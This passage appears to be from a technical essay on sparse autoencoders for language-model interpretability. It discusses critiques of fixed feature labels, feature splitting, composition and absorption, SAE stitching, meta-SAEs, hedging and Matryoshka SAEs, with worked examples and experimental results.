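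An SAE with enough latents may learn a separate latent for each combination of word and context merely because that solution is sparser, or because no other solution works. If a context about water moved "bank" in one direction and "current" in quite another, the two shifts would share no water direction, and a decoder with fixed directions could reproduce the vectors only with a separate latent for each combination. Smolensky's account of coffee in cups, cans and trees predicts this kind of variation with context.

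*PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for combinations of latents to the decoder to avoid the extra latents. The decoder can represent the financial use of "investing" through an interaction between a latent for the ending "-ing" and others for markets. Among the 10,000 most active latents, 292,361 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, or about 0.6%, had a non-negligible interaction. This suggests that addition is enough for most pairs, though a decoder that already contains a sum will naturally use it wherever it works. A language model rated how well the interaction matched the combined concept for 70,000 of the pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

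A decoder can always keep its directions fixed if it has enough of them. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) repeats a point by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point. Such an SAE would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. Smith compares this with a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

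Accurate reconstruction by a very wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence that features have fixed directions. Reuse of the same feature across many words is better evidence. For example, one of Liu and Han's financial components was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in one sentence, but stayed near zero throughout another sentence about a library. However, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that were active before. If the adjective simply added properties to the noun, most of those latents would stay on.

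### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He argues against a stronger view with two parts. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions. The second is what he calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each of these directions stands for something humans can interpret in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of latents would completely describe a model.

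A direction can have a definite function without representing anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might use a direction to count the steps of some internal procedure. Nobody could work out what that direction meant from a list of passages that activate it, because it wouldn't correspond to anything in them. Smith argues that it would be surprising if every intermediate step of a complex computation had a meaning in terms of inputs and outputs, and that labelling from examples would miss the steps that don't. He doesn't show that language models contain such counters.

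Smith also doubts that there is a fact about which concepts are simple. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines monosemanticity so that no two concepts may share a unit. A dog latent is then monosemantic if the list of concepts contains only "dog", but not if it contains greyhounds and poodles as separate entries. "Monosemantic" is therefore a relative term, but it can still be useful for comparisons. Smith allows that a latent can be more monosemantic than a neuron, which was the main claim of "Towards Monosemanticity".

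The argument most relevant to fixed labels borrows from Wittgenstein and holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the passages that most strongly activated these latents across the whole data set suggested something more specific. Someone who labelled the latents from those passages would have missed their role in relative clauses.

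A defender of the method can reply that both descriptions may be true. For example, a latent that is active mainly on plural words for animals still carries the information that the noun is plural, and a later layer can use that information and ignore the rest. The latent then has one activation condition but several uses. Its label still describes when it is active, but not what it is used for, which one would have to learn by looking at the rest of the network.

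Smith's remaining argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might have a mental picture of the board, but their knowledge of how a knight moves can be just a disposition to move knights correctly, without being written down anywhere. Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it ranks one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, the ranking may be stored somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole, in which case no dictionary of directions would list them.

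This is a strong argument against treating a catalogue of latents as complete, but it has less to do with whether those latents have fixed meanings. Smith expects some tacit computation in language models, but he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside one.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith writes that he should have stated in the title that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks that an infinite regress was probably always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. The regress does refute the idea that a latent explains understanding. If we learn that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic latent, we learn where the result is but little about how the network got it.

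But a label needn't explain understanding. A fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in a tank without understanding fuel. What it indicates depends on its connection to the tank, just as Smith thinks a feature's meaning depends on its connections to the rest of the network. The gauge's connection doesn't change between drives, and a trained network's weights don't change between runs. So features can have stable labels even if meaning is use. Whether a given latent has one depends on how much its use varies between contexts.

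One commenter on the essay complained that existing methods can't distinguish between the strong linear representation hypothesis being false and its being true with many features that humans can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the model of independent directions would count against the hypothesis. He also thinks SAEs remain useful for exploring and debugging models, as approximations rather than as a search for a model's "ground truth" variables. Exploring and debugging require some latents to have reliable labels in the contexts under study, but they don't require canonical units.

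### Grindrod's return to holism

Grindrod asks a different question, which is what language models suggest about the nature of meaning. Grindrod and colleagues had defended a holistic answer, but SAEs suggest instead that a word's representation is a bundle of features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", for instance, the model might remove the features *ferocious* and *dangerous* from "lion" and add *cuddly* and *soft*. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and argues that it is not currently plausible.

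Grindrod argues by analogy that an SAE's ability to rebuild an activation vector by adding up latents does not show that the latents are the vector's parts. Suppose every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be duplicates, and they can be used to rebuild many different words. Words that share a strip do so because of the font and where the cuts fall, not because of what the words mean.

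The analogy shows that reconstruction alone proves nothing about meaning, and the easily labelled latents from the shuffled language model in "Towards Monosemanticity" show the same with real data. But unlike with the better latents, no one could write a sensible description of the words that share a paper strip, and swapping a strip wouldn't change what a reader says next in a way that fits such a description. Grindrod grants that the labels are suggestive and that successful steering is evidence of a causal role, but notes that steering often requires activity well above the normal range and can make the model produce nonsense.

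Grindrod then examines the latents using an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*, in which Ishmael describes "growing grim" about the mouth. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, only four latents contribute noticeably to the vector for "growing".

| Label by a human | Label by a language model | Activity, as % of the latent's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | Forms of "grow", especially for literal growth | 45.44 |
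| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | First-person pronouns, actions, adverbs of time | 15.02 |
| Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort | 8.29 |

The automatic label for the last of these doesn't fit, since growing grim takes no physical effort. Grindrod read the passages that activate the latent most and found verbs applied to parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", which suits a sentence about a mouth. Together the four latents describe the role of "growing" in the sentence quite well. But they are disappointing as an analysis of its meaning, because the "grow" latent carries nearly all of the meaning by itself, much as the remainder of "red" did in Fodor's residuum problem.

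Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, which favors the feature composition view. But it is also a hard test for that view, because the model has only one layer and the latents come from the last step before the output. One would expect latents there to sort words by what is likely to follow, and a human labeled one of them that way. Latents from the middle of a deeper model would be a fairer place to look for components of meaning.

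Grindrod also sampled 25 labels from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They included salt, roofing materials, air conditioning systems, the phrase "working on", sports injuries, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. These don't look like a basic vocabulary for building other meanings. Grindrod doesn't expect wider dictionaries to help, because a dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more entries than the language has words, so nothing pushes it toward fundamental meanings. Grindrod sampled another 25 labels from a Matryoshka SAE, a design that makes some latents more general than others. The most general group included latents for conjunctions and forms of "to be", but also one for error handling in just-in-time compilation.

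Fifty labels is a small sample, and a language model wrote them, which probably makes some latents seem more specific than they are. Still, the evidence counts against reading a standard dictionary as a list of basic meanings, though much less against using SAEs for interpretability. To predict the word after "growing", a network needs to represent that the verb is a form of "grow", that it ends in "-ing", and that the sentence is in the first person. A description in those terms can be a good account of what the network represents even if it is a poor definition of "growing".

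After rejecting decomposition, Grindrod remarks that the way researchers build SAEs suggests atomism instead. They fix the number of directions in advance, label each one, and end up with a "flat dictionary" that contains little information about how its entries are related. This describes a list of labels fairly, but it is less fair to the SAE itself. The atomism comes from labelling latents one at a time and ignoring how they are related. Training sets all the latents together, and their directions contain plenty of information about these relations. Li and colleagues grouped the latents of one Gemma 2 2B dictionary twice, first by whether they tended to be active in the same stretches of text and then by the angles between their decoder directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance.

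Grindrod uses the same kind of structure to return to holism. If latents with related meanings lie close together, as words do, then features needn't be more basic than words. Both can be nodes in one network, where each node gets its meaning from its closeness to other nodes. But the closeness of related latents doesn't show that their meanings come from it. An atomist would also expect the directions for salt and pepper to be close, because salt and pepper occur in similar texts, and would say they are close because of what they mean. Grindrod's evidence against decomposition doesn't help settle this dispute.

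Grindrod raises a difficulty for the holistic picture. Features are directions in a continuous space, and if every direction counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many. It is hard to see how they could form a network of connected nodes. The problem is worse for the version of holism that Grindrod and colleagues defend, which identifies a word's meaning by its nearest neighbours. No feature would have a nearest neighbour, because there would always be another feature between any two.

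The proposed solution is that most directions have no meaning. Grindrod argues that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, or between the neighbouring latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary. So the meaningful features may be countable, except for some that seem continuous, like the threshold for being tall.

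This is an appeal to intuition, and some evidence points the other way. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations and gets the model to describe the result in words. When the researchers added an equal mix of two directions, which points halfway between them, the model often described a combination. Latents for love and enthusiasm and for coffee gave "love of coffee", and latents for rivers and for overflowing gave "river overflow". These are selected examples, and salt and air conditioning might well give nonsense. But at least some halfway points are meaningful, and the easiest way to keep the number of features finite is to say that such points are sums of features, not features themselves. A defender of SAEs can easily say this, but Grindrod could say it only by letting some meanings be composed of others, which is the idea that the return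 to holism was supposed to replace.

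## Feature splitting and composition in larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found that several narrower latents in a larger dictionary can replace one broad latent in a smaller one, which they call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. If latents were the network's own parts, one would expect a larger dictionary to keep the old latents and add the missing ones, not split the old ones.

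Two of the three base64 latents were easy to label, since one responds more strongly to letters and the other to digits. The team could not interpret the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It responds more strongly to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. The digit latent also affects the output slightly differently, giving less support to another digit coming next, probably because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

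Latents for technical writing split too. One latent in the smallest dictionary is active on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A more specific latent in the dictionary of 16,384 is active on "the" in texts about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But the pattern was "more complex than a tree", because some latents in the larger dictionaries drew on several latents in the smaller ones.

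Bricken and colleagues think the network has many similar features packed closely together, which a small dictionary can only summarise. If so, the narrow latents in a larger dictionary are closer to the network's actual features. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, suggests that narrow latents may instead result from feature composition, in which a wide SAE merges separate features so that fewer latents are active at once. For example, the network may have one feature for "the", one for mathematical prose and one for physics writing, while the SAE learns latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics. Till also worries that latents for common combinations could leave too few latents for rare features.

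### Why sparsity rewards merging

Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every object, but describing each object takes two of them, such as blue and square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so describing each object takes only one.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let $b$ and $s$ be the network's directions for blue and square, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that a blue square has the activation vector $b + s$. The six-latent dictionary rebuilds it with two activities of 1. The nine-latent dictionary has a direction of length 1 for blue squares, and needs an activity equal to the length of the whole vector:

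$$b + s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{L1 cost: } 1 + 1 = 2 \ \text{ against } \ \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty differs, and the nine-latent dictionary wins.

The encoder can also distinguish a blue square from a blue circle or a red square. With weights of $\sqrt{2}(b+s)$ and a bias of $-\sqrt{2}$, the latent's activity is $\sqrt{2}$ on the blue square and zero on the other two.

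Merging any two features with distinct directions lowers the sparsity penalty, even if they aren't perpendicular, because the length of a sum of vectors is less than the sum of their lengths unless they point the same way. For two features of strength 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.73. Merging *n* perpendicular features of strength 1 lowers it from *n* to √*n*. In a TopK SAE, merging two features instead frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

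As in the example of words and subjects, the number of latents required limits merging. A small dictionary has to reuse its latents across combinations, while a larger one has enough to give the most common combinations their own.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on artificial data with known features. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, which a small network compressed into two dimensions. There were four features and four combinations, so an SAE needed no more latents to learn the combinations than to learn the features. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations, across a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalty strengths. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found single features more often, but still not reliably.

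A commenter on Anders and colleagues' post called this result a success rather than a failure, because the SAE received only points in a plane, and the diagonals describe those points as well as the axes the experimenters had in mind. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the network correctly. The objection is convincing when every input is a pair of features, but weaker when most inputs contain a single feature, because many points then lie along the axes. Anders and colleagues also expected SAEs to learn the single features instead of the combinations in larger examples, where each combination would be rarer.

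### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out how much of a wider dictionary is new. The method transfers latents from one dictionary to another and measures the change in reconstruction error. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from the public Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

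Suppose we add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably contained that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues classified each latent in the larger dictionary by its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one. They classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below a threshold, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after examining how similarity related to the change in error.

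Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it above about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

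Reconstruction latents need a different procedure, since adding them would duplicate information. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could turn the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one, and continue in the same way up to 12,288 latents.

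Some latents in the larger dictionaries were linked to several in the smaller ones, as expected if the larger dictionaries had merged them. In the colour example, the latent for blue squares has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both blue and square, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. But a latent that merged three perpendicular features would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contained nothing new. The fall in error is therefore better evidence of missing information than the number of latents below the threshold.

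### Taking latents apart

If wide dictionaries contain merged latents, it should be possible to split them into their components. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It reconstructed each direction from about four meta-latents on average and explained 55.47% of the variance.

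A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. To test whether other decompositions also made sense, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are relevant, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. Knowing that one meta-latent concerned sport, for example, would often be enough to identify a latent for rugby.

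The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of latents in a small one.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) tries to prevent merging by training the two SAEs together and penalising the main SAE when its decoder directions are easy for the meta-SAE to rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activations by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

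The examples are less reassuring. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had two, one for "too" meaning "excessively", as in "too hot", and one for "too" meaning "also". Levinson reasonably counts this as separating two meanings, but the same change in a wider dictionary would be called splitting. The original latent scored 0.727 for interpretability, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174. A stronger penalty made the latents more correlated, perhaps because it forced apart directions that have something in common.

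### Parts of a direction and parts of a meaning

Levinson concedes that a latent for Einstein may be worth a place in the dictionary even if its direction can be decomposed. That seems right. To be a blue square is just to be blue and square, but there is more to being Einstein than being a famous German scientist, since Max Planck was one too.

The longer list of meta-latents for Einstein also includes electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a latent about the Android operating system include Californian cities. A language model might usefully associate these things with Einstein or Android when it predicts text, but they are not part of what the names mean.

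A version of Fodor's residuum problem arises here. If we remove the parts for scientist, Germany and fame from the Einstein direction, something must remain that distinguishes Einstein from Planck. If that remainder already picks out Einstein, the other parts show what the direction resembles, not how the network builds the concept. The meta-SAE leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, and that variance could easily include such remainders.

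*PolySAE* makes a related point with the name "Starbucks". A decoder that only adds directions can't represent the difference between "star" and "coffee" forming a company's name and merely occurring in the same text. In the paper's decoder, the strength of the learned interactions was almost unrelated to how often the latents occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). This suggests that the network also represents the combination of two features differently from their co-occurrence, a difference that decomposing the Starbucks direction into star and coffee would miss.

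Interventions would be better evidence. If "Germany" is a real part of the representation of Einstein, replacing it with "France" should change the model's answers about his nationality but not its answers about his physics. If the answers about physics also changed, the parts would be less separate than the sum implies.

### What splitting says about the network

It is still unclear how much of this comes from the network and how much from the SAE. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training objective alone is enough to produce splitting. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when some other latent is. Such a dictionary cannot have one latent for all dogs and another for labradors, since every labrador is a dog. The SAE can lower its loss by giving each breed a separate latent, or by keeping the dog latent inactive on breeds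 that have their own latents.

The argument does not depend on how the network uses the directions. A network could have a direction for dogs that later layers use whenever a dog of any breed appears, and a wide SAE could still have no latent for it. So the disappearance of a general latent is not evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

Dorrell's result concerns an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, but a real SAE behaved as predicted. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents in a GPT-2 Small dictionary broke the pairwise form of the condition on text like its training data. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, on French Wikipedia a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The training text therefore partly determines which latents can coexist.

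As Smith warned, splitting can also continue until every data point has its own latent, which is one optimal solution as the dictionary grows without limit. Dorrell shows that fewer latents are enough if several data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset, or if some are so close to the offset that ignoring them gives a lower loss than representing them.

In practice, the sparsity penalty can stop the process much earlier. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an experiment with small networks of 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple logical tasks. As the dictionary grew, the number of features the SAE found levelled off if the penalty was strong enough and kept growing if it was weak. With the strongest penalty, hardly any features remained. A plateau shows that the count is stable, though not that the SAE has found the right features. Peng, Kleinberg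 and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that general latents lost to splitting should return in still larger dictionaries, and they find some that do.

### Incomplete, divisible and dependent on width

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, which would have to be complete, atomic and unique.

The case against completeness is the most direct. Smaller dictionaries lack information that larger ones have, and this pattern showed no sign of ending within the tested range. The last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still reduced the error by about 6%. But an incomplete list can still consist of good units. Early tables of the chemical elements had gaps, and chemists filled them without discarding the elements they already had.

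The meta-SAE results are evidence against atomicity, at least for the large dictionary that the meta-SAE decomposed. They don't show that the meta-latents are atoms, since a still smaller dictionary might break those down too, or describe the same directions differently. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and are unsure whether any exist.

Uniqueness fails mainly between dictionaries of different widths. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which is high agreement, though that threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Changing the width changes the set of latents much more, and the training loss does not identify one width as correct. The assumption that a feature is independent of the dictionary therefore fails for latents. For example, "letters in base64" is a separate latent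 at one width and part of a broader latent at another, even though the network is the same.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's width to suit the task. They tested this by using single latents to predict properties of text, such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Wider dictionaries did better on some data sets but not on others. Their study covers only two fairly small language models and no dictionary as wide as those of Templeton and colleagues, so the results might change at much greater widths. Dorrell's argument gives little reason to expect width alone to change them, since a wider dictionary also has more room for merging.

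### Atomism and the choice of atoms

None of this refutes semantic atomism, which doesn't specify what the units of meaning are. A language with a word for every dog breed but no word for "dog" could be just as atomistic as English. The three base64 latents can each have a fixed label, and so can the one they replaced. Splitting shows that we can't identify the atoms from a single dictionary, which is a problem for any claim that a particular list of atoms is the right one.

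A wider dictionary also cannot always supply the atoms one wants. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one or more ReLU latents can isolate a concept only if no other vectors lie among those of the concept. If the vectors for poodles lie in the middle of those for other dogs, no set of latents that are all active on the other dogs can exclude the poodles. The paper concludes that splitting helps with polysemantic latents but is not a universal solution, especially where one concept includes another.

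There can still be good reasons to prefer one dictionary to another. Suppose the SAE's training data contain no blue triangles. The dictionary of combinations then has only eight latents, and no sum of them equals the vector for a blue triangle, but the dictionary with separate colours and shapes reconstructs that vector perfectly. If the network also treats blue triangles as it treats other blue things and other triangles, the six colour and shape latents describe the network better, even though the combinations are sparser.

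That reasoning depends on blue adding the same vector to every shape. If blue added different vectors to different shapes, an SAE would need a separate latent for each combination anyway, so we can't tell from the number of latents whether the features have fixed directions.

Decomposing the latents is more informative. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents could rebuild all nine combinations exactly if the directions for colours and shapes are fixed, but would leave an error if they change with the context. The meta-SAE for GPT-2 left 45% of the variance unexplained, but it had only 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active at a time, to reconstruct 49,152 latents. The unexplained variance may consist of ordinary fixed features that it had too few meta-latents to represent, or of contributions that differ from one combination to the next.

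## Feature absorption and unreliable general features

A larger dictionary sometimes replaces a broad latent with narrower ones. In other cases, it keeps the broad latent, but that latent is no longer active on some of the things its label covers because narrower latents represent the broad feature there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

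*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. Someone who read only the passages that most activated the latent in the larger dictionary would probably still label it "female words".

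### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption requires a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. Let $w$ be the network's direction for female words and $l$ its direction for what is specific to "Lily". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. If we ignore everything else, the activation vector is $w$ for "she" and $w + l$ for "Lily".

| Word | Activation vector | Activities without absorption | Activities with absorption |
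|---|---|---|---|
| she | $w$ | female 1, Lily 0 | female 1, Lily 0 |
| Lily | $w + l$ | female 1, Lily 1 | female 0, Lily 1.41 |

With absorption, the Lily latent's decoder direction is an equal mixture of $w$ and $l$. The female latent still has the decoder direction $w$, but its encoder weights are $w - l$, so its activity on "Lily" is 1 − 1 = 0. Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors perfectly. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on "Lily" for the same reason that merging blue and square did, and only one latent is active instead of two.

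Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption pays too. Suppose the Lily latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the female direction. If $p$ is the probability that both features are present and $q$ the probability that only the parent is, the expected total activity of the two latents is

$$p(2-\delta) + q$$

The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, so training should push $\delta$ towards 1. In the proof, the Lily latent's decoder direction can grow longer without penalty. If its length is fixed, as in the table, the loss falls less, but it still falls with each increase in $\delta$.

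Experiments on artificial data also show absorption. An SAE with four latents recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the other two features. An imperfect dependence also caused partial absorption. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

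### The first-letter experiment

To measure absorption, researchers need a general feature and a reliable way to tell where it is present. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as the feature. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then trained linear probes to recognise the first letter from the activation vector at that word, and used these probes as the standard for judging latents. Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The team also trained its own SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

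For most letters, one or two latents stood out as similar to the probe, but no dictionary's latents were as accurate as the probes. In very sparse dictionaries, the letter latents were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In less sparse dictionaries, they missed fewer of the right words but were active on more of the wrong ones.

One dictionary for the model's third layer has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. The latent is inactive on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

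Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the S direction, which in this dictionary came from a latent that anyone would label "short".

To count such cases, the team had to distinguish them from ordinary splitting, such as one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on the *k* most useful latents. If adding one more latent raised the F1 score by over 0.03, they treated the letter as split and included that latent. They then collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents were active. They counted one of these words as absorbed if ablating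 one latent had a much larger effect than ablating any other, and if that latent's direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the linear probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and wider or sparser dictionaries had more of it. The method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the letter latent is only weakly active. Bussmann and colleagues later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for one BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input.

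However, spelling is close to a worst case. A word determines its first letter, so every latent for a single word could absorb a first-letter feature. These rates don't measure how often latents for sarcasm or deception have similar gaps.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. In the best dictionaries this had a substantial effect on average, but it completely changed the answer for some words and did nothing for others. One would expect this variation if other latents carry the letter for some words.

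### What absorption does to a label

A latent with gaps can still have a fixed label, since "starts with S, except for 'short'" may be true of it in every context. But the simpler label "starts with S" is wrong, and the exceptions depend on which other latents the SAE learned. If the dictionary had no latent for "short", training would not have pushed the S latent to exclude that word. Absorption is therefore a clear case of a latent's meaning depending on the rest of the dictionary. It also makes a latent's inactivity weak evidence that the feature is absent, which is a problem for using latents as detectors.

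In a ReLU SAE, the other latents have this influence only during training. After training, each latent's activity depends only on the input and its own weights, but those weights already have a negative component along the absorbed child's direction. In a TopK SAE, latents also compete on every input, so a gap can come from either the learned weights or this competition.

Absorption also means that a latent's label can correctly describe its decoder direction but not when it activates, or the reverse. In the example above, the female latent still adds exactly the female direction, but it doesn't activate on "Lily" as its label implies it should. The Lily latent activates on exactly the right word, but it also adds the female direction, so steering with it would make the text more female in general as well as more about Lily.

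This looks a little like holism, since the range of one unit depends on its neighbours. Ordinary words behave similarly. People rarely call a square a rectangle, because "square" is more specific. Squares are still rectangles, so the habit reflects English vocabulary rather than a fact about shapes.

### Hedging and badly chosen sparsity

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, a latent for one feature picks up part of another that is correlated with it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trace this fault to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

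Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and a fifth of all female words are "Lily". A latent along the female-word direction $w$ reconstructs the other female words perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on "Lily". Tilting the latent slightly towards the "Lily" direction $l$ reduces that error but adds a small one to every other female word. The best direction is about $w + 0.24\,l$, which lowers the average squared error on female words from 0.2 to about 0.15. In an experiment with these proportions, the latent did contain about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the tilted latent is active on the same words. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one contains a negative amount of the other.

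To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They compared this with an SAE that had the same extra training but no extra latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents or fewer, but it was still above chance at 65,536. In one case, a single added latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking to style sheets. Unlike absorption, hedging therefore changes the general latent's decoder direction.

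The sparsity setting, L0, can also cause mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that an SAE mixes correlated features if L0 is too low, and reaches other solutions that also mix features if L0 is too high. They propose a way to estimate the correct L0, which worked in toy models. In language models, it identified the settings at which small groups of latents were best at detecting concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

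However, a single setting may not suit every feature. In the first-letter experiment, latents for rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while latents for some other letters did best with around 30 to 50 active latents.

### Can better training remove it?

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective should be able to prevent it. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. Bussmann and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B in which the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at all five sizes. Suppose the female latent is in the smallest dictionary and the Lily latent isn't. If the female latent were inactive on "Lily", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction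 would lack the information that the word is female, and the loss would rise.

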